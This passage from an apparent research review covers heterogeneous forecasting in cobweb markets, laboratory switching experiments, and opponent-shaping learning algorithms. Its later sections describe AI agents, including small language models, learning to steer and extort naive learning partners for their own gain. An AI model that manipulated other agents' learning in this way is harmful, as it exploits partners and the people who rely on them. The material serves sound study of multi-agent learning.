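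If β is infinite, all the farmers buy the costly forecast as soon as it is worthwhile. The price then lands exactly on its resting point and stays there, although the point is unstable. Hommes notes that even the smallest random shock restarts the divergence. The rational farmers can't drive out the others, because whenever they take over they remove the price changes that made it worth being rational. This is a counterexample to Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that rational traders would drive irrational ones out of a market.

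In this model, competition between the forecasts doesn't destabilize a market that is stable under the free forecast. If s is smaller than d, the price settles when everyone uses the free forecast, and it still settles at every intensity of choice when farmers can also buy the perfect one. When the market is unstable under the free forecast, the perfect forecast would stabilize it, but farmers stop buying it once the price settles. The regular or chaotic fluctuations arise because farmers repeatedly give up the perfect forecast.

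### When selection removes useless forecasts

One objection to the switching rule is that it keeps some farmers paying for the forecast even when it is the worse choice. Branch and McGough (2006), in *Replicator dynamics in a Cobweb model with rationally heterogeneous expectations*, replaced the rule with a form of replicator dynamics, under which the share using the less profitable forecast keeps shrinking. This might make the market calmer, since farmers eventually abandon a forecast that is never worth its price.

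The resting point is now unstable at any positive cost, however slowly farmers switch, because at rest the share of buyers falls towards zero instead of levelling off. In simulations with C = 1 and supply twice as responsive to price as demand, a slight increase in the switching speed doubled the cycle from 18 seasons to 36. At higher speeds prices looked chaotic, though Branch and McGough didn't prove that they were.

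They did prove that forecasters persist. Whenever the share of forecasters falls below a certain level, it later rises above it, and the same holds for users of the free forecast. Invasion is therefore easier than in the well-mixed version of the L and H game, where forecasters needed a critical mass. In the cobweb market a single farmer can act on a forecast, and while forecasters are rare the price swings keep growing until a forecast is worth more than any given cost. But the proof depends on straight supply and demand lines, which put no limit on the swings.

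An earlier model needed random shocks to get the same result. In *Behavioural Heterogeneity under Evolutionary Pressure*, Sethi and Franke (1995) studied producers who benefit from raising output when others raise theirs. Some pay to work out what to expect, and others adjust their expectations by a free rule. Those who pay do well if the calculation is cheap or the environment varies a lot, but the others generally survive too. Branch and McGough explain that without shocks, those who pay die out.

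Sethi and Franke also found that output is more variable when the long-run share of optimisers is larger, so an economy with more foresight need not be calmer. This may be partly because a variable environment makes optimising worthwhile. Optimisers may also pass each shock on at once, whereas the others would respond slowly and smooth it out.

### Judging a forecast by what it will earn

The farmers in the table look ahead when they plant, but they choose a forecast by last season's profits. Brock, Dindo and Hommes (2006), in *Adaptive rational equilibrium with forward looking agents*, asked what happens if farmers instead compare the profits that each forecast will bring next season.

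This assumption is puzzling because a farmer who knew those profits could work out the price and wouldn't need to buy the forecast. Brock and colleagues avoid this problem by imagining an expert manager who announces what a farmer would earn with and without the manager's help, but keeps the fee secret. They offer this as a theoretical benchmark, not a description of real markets.

The resting point becomes unstable at the same intensity as before. Above that intensity, the market now always settles into the two-season cycle, so there is no longer any chaos. With the numbers used here and β = 5, the price alternates between 0.56 above and 0.56 below its resting point. The same cycle exists when farmers look back at past profits, but it is unstable. In the limit of infinite intensity, the maximum price range is only 37% as large with forward-looking choice as with backward-looking choice.

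The cycle is stable because farmers foresee a costly price change and buy the forecast before it happens. As more of them buy, the expected change shrinks, so the rest have less reason to buy. Buying stops with some farmers still free riding, so nobody overreacts, but the price never settles.

Chaos can return if farmers misjudge their own profits. In another version of the model, farmers who don't hire the manager estimate next season's profit by assuming that the price won't change. After a high price they expect to do well, so they don't hire the manager. Some of these mistakes are large enough that nearly everyone hires the manager at once. Prices become chaotic again if the market is unstable enough and the intensity is high, but the swings stay about as small as with exact estimates.

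Cheaper rules can also compete when the cycle is regular. In a two-season cycle, the price from two seasons earlier is a perfect forecast. When Brock and colleagues added this rule at a cost below C, it almost drove out the original forecast, and the cycle shrank. When they made it free, a smaller three-season cycle appeared. When they offered free rules that copied the price from two, three, four and five seasons earlier, the market settled into a steady state. Farmers spread across these rules respond, taken together, to an average of past prices, even though none of the rules contains any insight into the market.

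Branch (2002), in *Local convergence properties of a cobweb model with rationally heterogeneous expectations*, had already shown that a single averaging rule can have this effect. With d = 0.5 and s = 1.35, adding a free forecast based on a long average of past prices raises the critical intensity from 0.78 to about 1.7. If supply were less than twice as responsive as demand, this forecast would stabilise the market at any intensity. But it has to be free, because if it costs more than using the last price, eager farmers abandon it near the resting point just as they abandon the perfect forecast.

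We couldn't tell from these price patterns whether types are competing. Brock and colleagues prove that a single representative farmer who chooses each season how accurate a forecast to buy can produce exactly the same prices as a population that switches between two forecasts.

### Does slow switching prevent the chaos?

Slow switching makes the swings in the cobweb market larger, even though forecasters and myopic agents in the L and H game ended up on a small steady cycle in simulations where types changed slowly. If β is 5 but only a tenth of the farmers reconsider their forecast each season, the deviation reaches 3.8 from the same starting price as in the table, three times the largest deviation in the table. This happens because the price more than doubles its distance from rest each season while few farmers are buying the costly forecast. Slow reconsideration also does not widen the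 range of intensities at which the two-season cycle is stable.

The two models behave differently when the share of forecasters is held fixed. In the L and H game, payoffs and the environment are bounded, so the swings stay limited even with few forecasters. If the share changes slowly, the swings can settle at the size where the benefit of forecasting just covers its cost. In the cobweb market, the swings disappear at any fixed share above 31% and grow without limit at any share below it, so a slow adjustment always overshoots.

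In the cobweb market, the small steady cycle arises when farmers correctly judge what a forecast will earn, and chaos arises when they respond strongly to what it earned last time. The replicator results suggest that chaos doesn't depend on the exact switching formula, but it does seem to require that many farmers can change forecasts from one season to the next. The irregular runs in the L and H game also occurred in the version where types changed fastest, but the two versions differed in other ways.

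### A cycle that neither type would have alone

Competition between types can also create a cycle from nothing. Rand, Tomlin and colleagues (2017), in *Cyclical population dynamics of automatic versus controlled processing*, show this with the automatic and deliberate decision-makers mentioned earlier. Let y be the share of deliberate agents and v the payoff advantage of deliberating before costs. Then

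dy/dt = y(1 − y)[v − c − w(1 − y)]

dv/dt = (1 − y − v)/τ

Here c is the fixed cost of deliberating, and w is an extra cost that automatic agents impose, for instance by taking resources that deliberate agents were saving. The second equation describes how deliberate agents improve their surroundings, for example through technology, until automatic agents can do well there too, which makes deliberating less valuable. The lag τ is how long this takes.

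A population of only one type comes to rest. If everyone acts automatically, the world becomes harsh and stays harsh, and if everyone deliberates, it becomes comfortable and stays that way. When both types are present and c + w is below 1, they coexist, but they settle down only if τ is less than

(1 − w)² / [c·w·(1 − c − w)]

With c = 0.5 and w = 0.15, the resting point has 41% deliberate agents and becomes unstable when τ exceeds 27.5. Rand and colleagues simulated τ = 50 and found a lasting cycle. Deliberate agents spread in a harsh world and gradually make it comfortable. Automatic agents then take over because they avoid the penalty for deliberating, and the world deteriorates until deliberation is advantageous again.

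Cycling in this version requires the extra cost w, which creates the incentive to follow the crowd. If w is zero or negative, the types coexist without cycling. Cycling also requires the delay, and Rand and colleagues point out that the two types coexisted steadily in earlier models where they had no effect on their environment.

The cycle also appeared in several variants of the model. It occurred in simulations of 100 agents who each deliberated only some of the time, once the lag was long enough. In a version where the environment improves or worsens depending on whether deliberation passes a threshold, cycles could occur even when deliberate agents benefited from automatic ones, but only if the environment responded quickly. In an earlier simulation, *The evolution and devolution of cognitive control* found that deliberation could also go extinct. The equations can't produce extinction,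 because a share that follows replicator dynamics never quite reaches zero. In a small population, the deliberate type could die out at the low point of a cycle and could then return only through mutation or migration.

Deliberation here is broader than forecasting, since the equations only give it a payoff advantage and don't specify what the agents predict. The mechanism still carries over to forecasting. If a way of deciding that takes more resources improves conditions for those who don't use it, and the improvement arrives late, selection between the two ways of deciding can oscillate even though neither would oscillate alone.

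### How people switch in the laboratory

The cobweb market's behaviour depends heavily on the intensity of choice, so it matters how people actually switch between forecasts. *A laboratory experiment on the heuristic switching model* (Anufriev, Chernulich and Tuinstra, 2018) reports the first controlled test of the Brock–Hommes mechanism. Eighty participants, in groups of ten, chose repeatedly between two investments, A and B. Choosing A stabilised a hidden market variable, while choosing B destabilised it. B paid more when the variable was near zero, and A paid more when it was far from zero. Participants saw the past profits of both options, but not the variable or the equations behind it.

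Each person played 40 periods with a forecasting cost of 0.1 and 40 with a cost of 8, where the cost is A's disadvantage in a calm market. If people respond only to last period's profits and have no bias towards either option, the group can hold a steady state at intensities up to about 18 when the cost is low, but only up to about 0.23 when it is high. The same people should therefore be calm only in the low-cost periods.

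At first, the results roughly matched the theory. The low-cost groups were stable, and the high-cost groups went through bubbles and crashes. But the bubbles and crashes faded as people gained experience. The high-cost groups remained more volatile than the low-cost ones, yet their behaviour became consistent with a steady state. Anufriev and colleagues estimated a much lower intensity of choice in the high-cost setting, meaning that people had become less sensitive to differences in profit where reacting to them caused instability.

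That is a problem for the chaotic results, which assume the intensity is a fixed trait. If people react less when a market is turbulent, they may leave the chaotic range by themselves. The experiment tests only how participants switch between options whose effects were built in, though. They never forecast anything, so it doesn't test whether people would pay for a forecast.

Other evidence also supports the idea that people switch, but doesn't settle how strongly. In *Microfoundations for switching behavior in heterogeneous agent models*, Anufriev, Bao and Tuinstra (2016) had people choose among funds whose returns were fixed in advance. A similar switching formula, with a bias towards some options, described their choices fairly well. In other experiments, people forecast prices, and groups under the same conditions produced different patterns. Prices converged slowly in some groups, kept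 oscillating in others, and oscillated less and less in the rest. In *Evolutionary Selection of Individual Expectations and Aggregate Outcomes in Asset Pricing Experiments*, Anufriev and Hommes (2012) reproduced all three patterns with one model in which people switch towards whichever forecasting rules have recently done best.

Kukacka and Sacht (2023), in *Estimation of Heuristic Switching in Behavioral Macroeconomic Models*, estimated the intensity of choice from US economic data. But estimates from different markets are hard to compare, because the intensity depends on the units of profit. An intensity of 5 with a forecasting cost of 1 has the same effect on stability as an intensity of 50 with a cost of 0.1, so we can't tell from an estimate whether a market is in the calm or the chaotic range unless we also know what its forecasts cost.

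## What changes when agents predict each other's learning?

A fishing crew can forecast the fish stock, but its own catch barely changes that stock. An agent that keeps meeting the same learner has more influence, because the learner learns partly from what the agent does. If the agent can predict how the learner will learn, it can choose actions that teach the learner to behave in ways that benefit the agent. Machine-learning researchers call this opponent shaping.

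### Does deeper reasoning drive out shallower reasoning?

Economists studied how the ability to predict others might evolve well before machine-learning researchers did. A common model sorts agents by depth of reasoning. A level-0 agent acts at random, a level-1 agent gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 agent gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. The game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, shows why the deepest reasoners needn't win:

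| | The other swerves | The other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerving earns | 2 | 1 |
| Going straight earns | 3 | −1 |

Against a random driver, swerving earns 1.5 on average and going straight earns 1, so level-1 drivers swerve. Level-2 drivers expect others to swerve, so they go straight. In a population of only level-2 drivers, everyone crashes and earns −1, while a level-1 newcomer earns 1. The two levels coexist when a third of the drivers are level 2 and both levels earn about 1.67.

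*Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions* (Mohlin, 2009) applied replicator dynamics to a close variant of these types. In games like Chicken, all levels can coexist. In coordination games, everyone above level 0 chooses the same action, so reasoning beyond level 1 earns nothing extra. The deepest reasoners take over in some games, such as the Traveller's Dilemma, where slightly undercutting the other player earns a bonus. But even in those games, shallower reasoners can survive if deeper ones recognise them. The published version, *Evolution of theories of mind* (Mohlin, 2012), confirms that lower types coexist with higher ones in the level-k model above under plausible conditions. The 2009 analysis leaves out the cost of reasoning, which would favour the shallower types further.

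Stahl built a pioneering model of this kind in 1993. As Mohlin describes it, its lowest types are preprogrammed to fixed strategies, and higher types work out what those below them will do. An agent preprogrammed to the right strategy earns exactly as much as one that works it out, so reasoning helps only when the simpler agents have the wrong strategy. That should happen more often if the game keeps changing. Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2014) argue that knowing other players' preferences helps most when new games keep arriving, because a naive agent has to learn each one through repeated exposure.

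*Evolution of a Theory of Mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) studies the centipede game, in which players take turns. It finds that limited reasoning about others evolves in this game if agents sometimes reason wrongly and are tempted by larger future gains.

### A leader who can steer a subordinate

The agents in the level-k model predict what others will do but don't try to change it. *Foresight in a Game of Leadership* (Perry and Gavrilets, 2020) studies a leader who tries to change what a subordinate does. The subordinate can produce a good or shirk, and the leader can inspect or not. Suppose producing costs the subordinate 3 and yields a benefit of 4, which the two share equally. Inspecting costs the leader 0.5. Punishing a shirker costs the leader another 0.5 and the subordinate 2.

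The subordinate then produces only if it expects an inspection. But inspecting never benefits the leader within the same round, so a myopic leader doesn't inspect, the subordinate shirks, and both earn zero. Level-k reasoning and fictitious play don't help, because in both the leader assumes that inspection won't change the subordinate's behaviour.

A leader with foresight expects the subordinate to respond next round to what the leader does now. If the leader puts weight ω on next round's payoff and 1 − ω on this round's, inspecting a shirker is worthwhile when 2ω > 1 − ω, or ω > 1/3. Once the subordinate produces, the leader has no one to punish, but inspecting stays worthwhile if ω > 1/5. The leader then earns 1.5 a round and the subordinate −1.

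Foresight therefore benefits the leader at the subordinate's expense, although their combined payoff rises by 0.5. In this model the subordinate always loses, since it would never produce without the threat. Perry and Gavrilets don't let decision rules compete, but a leader with foresight earns more than a myopic one. They also found that inspection and production can arise without foresight, through selective imitation, in which agents copy others who earn more.

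### The LOLA update, term by term

LOLA, the algorithm that Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, applies the same idea to gradient learning. Let x and y be the parameters of two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. A LOLA learner predicts that the opponent will take a naive policy gradient step

Δy = η ∂V₂/∂y

where η is the opponent's assumed learning rate, and it tries to raise V₁(x, y + Δy), its payoff after that step. For a small step this is roughly V₁ + Δy · ∂V₁/∂y. Its derivative with respect to x has three terms:

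∂V₁/∂x + η (∂²V₁/∂x∂y)(∂V₂/∂y) + η (∂V₁/∂y)(∂²V₂/∂x∂y)

- The naive gradient, ∂V₁/∂x, is what a myopic learner would follow.
- The look-ahead term, η (∂²V₁/∂x∂y)(∂V₂/∂y), corrects that gradient for where the opponent is about to be.
- The shaping term, η (∂V₁/∂y)(∂²V₂/∂x∂y), multiplies the effect of x on the opponent's step by what that step is worth to the learner.

Foerster and colleagues dropped the look-ahead term to concentrate on shaping.

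In Chicken, let x and y be the two drivers' probabilities of going straight. Then V₁ = 2 + x − y − 3xy, and the first driver's naive gradient is 1 − 3y. If both drivers go straight a third of the time, both naive gradients are zero, so two naive learners stay where they are. The look-ahead term is also zero because the opponent isn't about to move, so an agent that only predicted its opponent would stay there too.

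The shaping term is positive, so it pushes the LOLA learner towards going straight. With η = 0.2, the opponent's predicted step is 0.2(1 − 3x), so each unit added to x lowers that step by 0.6. Each unit taken off y raises the LOLA learner's payoff by 1 + 3x = 2, which makes the shaping term 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The naive opponent learns to swerve, and the LOLA learner ends up earning 3 while the opponent earns 1, compared with 1.67 each at the start.

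An agent can't always shape another's learning. In the prisoner's dilemma that Foerster and colleagues use, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner −3. Defecting gets a player 1 more whatever the other does, so in a single round the shaping term is zero. When the game repeats, an agent can make cooperation worthwhile by responding to the other's last move. Two LOLA learners mostly learned tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. They averaged −1.06, while two naive learners averaged −1.98.

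LOLA can also damp cycles. In the matching pennies example with steps of 0.5, two LOLA learners move exactly as the extragradient learners did, so the swings shrink by about 10% a round. One LOLA learner facing a naive one stops the swings from growing but doesn't shrink them. In Foerster and colleagues' repeated version of the game, LOLA pairs settled on playing heads half the time in 98.8% of runs, while naive pairs never did.

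The basic method requires access to the opponent's parameters. In a game where two agents collect coins, LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters picked their own colour about 80% of the time, a sign of cooperation. When they had to infer the parameters from behaviour, the rate fell to about 60%.

### When each learner thinks the other will yield

A LOLA learner assumes its opponent is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls the method inconsistent because this assumption is false whenever two LOLA learners meet. In Chicken with η = 0.2, two LOLA learners that start alike both move towards going straight, each expecting the other to swerve. They end up crashing every time and earn −1 each.

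Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, call this behaviour "arrogant" and illustrate it with two riders on a tandem who face opposite ways. They pedal with forces x and y, and each tries to minimise a loss:

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x,  L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

The riders need to balance each other, but each prefers to pedal forwards. Naive learners come to rest where x + y = 1, and their losses there add up to zero. Two LOLA learners with a learning rate α, using all three terms, can settle only where

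x + y = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α)

With α = 0.1 this is 1.33, and the average loss is 4/9, as Letcher and colleagues also found in 300 simulated runs. Both riders push too hard because each expects the other to ease off.

The same behaviour works against a naive rider. The naive rider keeps easing off and eventually pedals backwards, while the LOLA rider pushes ever harder. Once their combined force levels off, the naive rider's loss rises by as much as the LOLA rider's falls.

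The false assumption can't be the only reason that LOLA learners leave an equilibrium, because in Chicken a LOLA learner leaves the mixed equilibrium even when its opponent is naive. It leaves because the shaping term isn't zero there. When Letcher and colleagues removed that term, learners with small enough steps converged to nearby stable equilibria, but they mostly defected in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their compromise, stable opponent shaping, limits the shaping term when it conflicts with the other two terms in the update and fades it out near an equilibrium. It played tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA and brought the average loss in the tandem game to zero.

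### Learning over the opponent's whole learning process

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) describes a method, M-FOS, with which an agent can learn to influence an opponent over many steps. M-FOS treats the opponent's entire learning process as one long game. In each move of this long game, the agent chooses a policy for a whole episode of the ordinary game and receives that episode's payoff as its reward. The opponent then updates its own policy, and the next move begins. After 100 such updates, the agent adjusts how it chooses policies and starts again with a new opponent. It finds out by trial and error how opponents learn, so it needs no formula for their learning rule.

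In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until a naive learner has become cooperative. It then alternates between outright defection and an extortion-like policy that rewards cooperation just enough to keep it going, so the naive learner's policy swings back and forth. In matching pennies, M-FOS leads the naive learner in a cycle and wins 0.20 a round, while LOLA settles near the equilibrium and wins 0.02. A shaper with a longer view can keep a cycle going because it profits from the cycling.

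*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) simplified M-FOS into a method called Shaper. It uses a single neural network whose memory carries over from one episode to the next, so the network can track how the opponent changes. In a finite version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Shaper earned −0.1 a round against naive learners, which earned −2.8. With the payoffs above, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so these averages imply that the naive learner cooperated in nearly every round and Shaper in about one in ten.

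Shaper benefits from its memory across episodes. When the opponent stopped learning after two episodes, Shaper earned −0.8, compared with −1.25 for a version without that memory. But an agent can also beat a naive learner without shaping it. Khan and colleagues found that in the coin game, a trained agent could do well by grabbing all the coins before a beginner reached them, which left the beginner little to learn from.

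### How much can a shaper take?

An agent that always defects in this prisoner's dilemma earns at least −2. If the opponent always earns at least that much, a shaper can earn at most −0.5, by cooperating half the time while the opponent always cooperates. M-FOS earned −0.71 against an opponent that computed its best reply before each episode. Shaper's −0.1 is above the −0.5 limit, so it depends on an opponent that learns too slowly to secure the −2 it could get by defecting.

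No-regret learners are better protected, because in the long run they do at least as well as the best fixed action. In matching pennies that action earns at least zero on average, so a shaper can't keep winning. Shaper averaged 0.9 against naive learners there, so those learners still had high regret when play ended. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating in every round, so a no-regret learner must defect almost always. This protects it from extortion but also keeps it from cooperating, because standard regret ignores how the other agent would have responded.

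In other games, a no-regret learner is still easy to steer. A driver who always goes straight in Chicken soon teaches it to swerve and earns 3. A shaper can sometimes do better than with any fixed policy by exploiting the learner's memory. The following example adapts one that Deng, Schneider and Sivan published in 2019. The learner chooses A, B or C, and the shaper chooses U or D:

| Learner's action | Shaper plays U | Shaper plays D |
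|---|---|---|
| A | Learner 0.1, shaper 0 | Learner −1, shaper 0 |
| B | Learner −1, shaper −1 | Learner 1, shaper −1 |
| C | Learner 0, shaper −1 | Learner 0, shaper 1 |

Suppose the learner picks the action with the highest total payoff so far, as Hedge nearly does in a long game. The shaper plays U for 500 rounds and then D for 500. The learner plays A in the first half, bringing A's total to 50. In the second half A loses 1 a round, so after 50 rounds the learner switches to C. B would now earn 1 a round, but its total is still far below zero and recovers only at the end. The learner therefore plays C for the remaining 450 rounds, and the shaper earns 1 in each.

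The shaper averages 0.45 a round, although no fixed mix of U and D could earn it more than zero. The learner earns zero in total, the same as if it had played B or C in every round, so it has no regret.

A stronger guarantee, no swap regret, removes this advantage. A learner has no swap regret if it couldn't have earned more by replacing every use of one action with another. This learner has swap regret, because playing B in the rounds when it played C would have earned it 450 more. Without swap regret, each action must be a best reply to the shaper's average behaviour in the rounds when the learner uses it, so the shaper can't earn more than it could with a fixed mix of actions.

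### Can shapers invade?

We can use the payoffs from these experiments to estimate whether shapers would spread. Suppose agents pair up at random, stay together for a whole learning run, and leave copies in proportion to what they earn, with no penalty for shaping. The last column shows the share of the population at which shapers would stop spreading.

| Game and newcomer | Two naive learners | Newcomer with a naive partner | Its naive partner | Two newcomers | Final share |
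|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, LOLA | −1.99 | −1.28 | −1.54 | −1.04 | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS | −1.98 | −0.51 | −2.14 | −1.01 | 100% |
| Chicken, LOLA | 0 | 0.94 | −0.97 | −85.96 | 1% |
| Gridworld, M-FOS | 5.56 | 15.49 | 23.88 | 16.25 | 57% |
| Gridworld, Shaper | 5.56 | 22.44 | 21.49 | 16.48 | 77% |

The results in the first two rows come from Foerster and colleagues and from Lu and colleagues. The Chicken results are also from Lu and colleagues, who used a harsher version in which each driver loses 100 in a crash. The gridworld results are from Khan and colleagues. In that game, agents move around a grid collecting "cooperate" and "defect" coins, which determine how they play the prisoner's dilemma when they interact.

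In every row, a rare newcomer earns more than the naive residents, so it can invade without a critical mass. In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA raises its naive partner's payoff, but M-FOS, which steers the partner more effectively, lowers it. In the gridworld, both Shaper and its partner gain. Shaper takes most of the "defect" coins early on, so its partner collects "cooperate" coins and learns to cooperate.

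Whether newcomers keep spreading depends on how they fare against one another. In Chicken, LOLA learners can't grow beyond about 1% of the population, because two of them nearly always crash when they meet. In the gridworld, shapers stop spreading once a naive learner among them earns as much as they do. M-FOS helps its naive partner so much that the partner earns more than M-FOS does.

The payoffs when two newcomers meet are the least certain, because they depend heavily on training. Lu and colleagues first trained M-FOS against naive learners and gradually introduced copies of itself as opponents, because training that starts with copies is unstable. The gridworld shapers had trained only against naive learners before they met each other. The training method can also change the outcome between different kinds of shapers. When Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with a genetic algorithm, it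 exploited LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma, earning −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. When they used a standard reinforcement learning method, both earned about −1.

The calculation also ignores any fitness penalty for shaping. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2015) studies a related case, in which greater cognitive ability carries a fitness penalty but lets agents completely deceive less able opponents. A penalty for shaping would reduce the final shares in the lower rows, and a large enough one would prevent invasion. Lasting pairs also matter, because a naive learner that meets many partners learns only a little from each.

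### Shaping between language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted these methods to language models. Two copies of a small open model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, played repeated games, and reinforcement learning adjusted both. The naive copy updated after every 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five such episodes, and its prompt included a running count of past outcomes. After training, the pairs earned these average payoffs per round:

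| Game | Two naive models | Shaper | Its naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In Chicken, the shaper gains almost exactly what its partner loses. In the stag hunt, where hunting a stag gives a high payoff only if both players do it, the shaper and its partner gain equally. Most pairs of naive models had settled for hares. If two shapers also hunt stags together, shapers would lose their advantage as they became common, because nearly every naive model would be paired with a shaper and earn as much as shapers do. Even a small payoff penalty for shaping would then stop shapers from taking over.

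Giving a naive model a summary of past play wasn't enough to reproduce the effect. But the naive models again protected themselves poorly. The one in the prisoner's dilemma would have earned at least 1 by always defecting, and the one in matching pennies could have broken even by choosing at random. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only this small model, so their experiments don't show how well a larger one would resist shaping. Each move was also a single word-like token, so the agents couldn't negotiate.

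All these shapers are designed to learn more slowly than their opponents. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, removed that difference in speed. They trained neural networks that read the full history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a random fixed strategy. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they faced, so they learned to work it out during the game and adapt.

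This ability made them open to extortion. When Weis and colleagues froze an agent that adapted in this way and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to push it into unfair cooperation. When two such extortionists then trained against each other, they pushed each other into cooperating.

Agents trained on the full mix of opponents also learned to cooperate, even with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that has no built-in model of how others learn. When Weis and colleagues told the agents whom they were facing or removed the fixed strategies from training, the agents ended up defecting. In the runs that led to cooperation, every agent adapted quickly within a game, as a naive learner does between games. Over many games, each agent also learned to shape others that adapt in the same way. Cooperation therefore required opponents varied enough to make adapting worthwhile,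 but not separate populations of naive learners and shapers.

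## What happens when learning-aware agents are mixed into a large population?

A shaper benefits from what it teaches another agent only if the two keep playing each other. In a large population, they may never meet again, so other agents get the benefit.

Bouteiller and colleagues simulated a population of 200,000 agents. At each step they paired all the agents at random, each pair played a one-shot game, and every agent then updated its policy once. Some agents were naive learners using policy gradient, and others used LOLA, which takes the opponent's next learning step into account. Each agent kept its learning rule for the whole simulation, and no agent died, reproduced or copied another. The simulations can therefore show whether learning-aware agents calm a population, but not whether such agents would invade one.

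### Rock-paper-scissors becomes calm and uniform

When all the agents are naive, they split into three groups of about equal size. One group almost always plays rock, another paper and the third scissors. Policy gradient changes such one-sided policies very slowly, so the agents get stuck. After about 4,000 steps, one group becomes slightly larger than the others by chance. A few agents keep switching to the action that beats the largest group's action, the group they join becomes the largest, and the population starts to cycle.

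In a population of LOLA learners, all the agents soon play each action a third of the time, without splitting into groups or cycling. The whole population still ended up at this mix when 70% of the agents were naive learners.

LOLA learners move towards the even mix because the game is zero-sum. A LOLA learner expects its opponent to take a step that raises the opponent's payoff, and any such gain is the learner's loss. To a first approximation, the learner maximises

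V₁ − η‖∂V₂/∂y‖²

in the same notation as the LOLA update. The second term is smallest when the opponent has nothing to gain by changing its policy. The even mix achieves this against every opponent, so LOLA learners can head for it even though their partners keep changing.

The population loses its diversity in the process. Specialists in three different actions coexist in the naive population, while all agents in the LOLA population behave alike. Biologists use rock-paper-scissors to explain how species of unequal competitive strength can coexist, but in this model learning awareness removes that coexistence.

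Selection would not favour the agents that calm the cycles. An agent that plays the even mix earns zero on average against any opponent, and the population always averages zero, so the naive learners also average zero. If learning awareness lowered an agent's payoff even slightly, the LOLA learners would decline, just as forecasters do once the environment is steady.

### Stag hunt needs a large majority

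In the stag hunt, hunting a hare always earns 1, while hunting a stag earns s if the partner does the same and nothing otherwise. Bouteiller and colleagues started the agents with policies scattered around a 50% chance of hunting stags. With s = 1.8, a naive population ends up hunting hares and a LOLA population ends up hunting stags. In a mixed population, the LOLA learners lead everyone to hunt stags only if they make up more than 86% of it. This threshold falls as s rises and reaches zero at s = 2.

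We can see why by working out the first step. If half of all choices are stag, a stag hunter earns 0.9 on average, so the naive gradient towards stag is −0.10. With the learning rate of 1 used in the simulations, LOLA's extra terms add 0.18 for an agent at the midpoint, which makes its gradient +0.08. If every agent started at the midpoint, LOLA learners would only have to outnumber naive ones by five to four. But LOLA's estimated influence is smaller on opponents with lopsided policies, and many of the scattered starting policies are lopsided, which probably explains much of the higher threshold. At s = 2, naive learners start out indifferent, so even a small added gradient towards stag is enough.

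A LOLA learner that gives up hares to encourage its partner to hunt stags has about a one in 200,000 chance of meeting that partner at the next step. Hunting stags earns more than hunting hares only when more than five in nine choices are stag. Below that share, the agents doing the encouraging earn less than the others. A few LOLA learners in a naive population would never raise the share of stag choices that high, so they would earn less than their neighbours for as long as they hunted stags more often.

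### Hawk-dove takes longer to settle

In hawk-dove, two doves share food and earn 1 each, a hawk that meets a dove earns 2 and leaves it nothing, and two hawks injure each other. A single LOLA policy trained against itself learns to play hawk 70% of the time, which is more often than at equilibrium, and it earns less than it would there. Letcher and colleagues called this overconfidence "arrogance".

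In the large population, this error doesn't affect the final average. Most agents, whether naive or LOLA, become near-permanent hawks or doves, in proportions that match the mixed equilibrium. LOLA learners commit to one action sooner, but the population average takes longer to settle, so learning awareness has the opposite of a calming effect here. When Bouteiller and colleagues mixed the two types, each made up half of the hawks and half of the doves. Both types must therefore earn the same on average, so selection again favors neither.

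Random pairing can also change the outcome even when no agent is learning-aware. In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) studied 1,000 naive learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation earns 3 a round and mutual defection 1. In fixed pairs, the learners averaged only slightly more than 1. When they changed partners after every learning step, their average payoff fell at first but eventually reached 3. So if a population of learning-aware agents does better than fixed pairs of naive learners, changing partners may be the reason. Bouteiller and colleagues avoid this problem by pairing learning-aware and naive agents in the same way.

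### More shapers can make a group worse off

In small groups that stay together, a shaper can collect more of the benefit. According to *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), earlier studies often found that adding one learning-aware agent to a group of naive learners improved the outcome for everyone. In *Leading the Pack* (2023), Souly, Willi and colleagues tested the effect of having several by mixing Shaper agents with naive learners in groups of three to five. Each group played games of 100 rounds, and the naive learners updated after each game.

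In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the group's total payoff was highest when about a third of the players were shapers, and it fell when shapers became the majority. Souly and colleagues attribute the fall to shapers exploiting the remaining naive learners too heavily.

Their payoffs show how this can happen. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises each other player's by 2. Take the extreme case in which shapers always defect and get every naive learner to cooperate. In a group of three, the payoffs relative to everyone defecting are:

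| Shapers in the group | Each shaper earns | Each naive learner earns | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | – | 0 |

One shaper makes everyone better off, because the two naive learners now cooperate with each other as well as with the shaper. When a second shaper replaces one of the naive learners, nobody cooperates with the one that remains.

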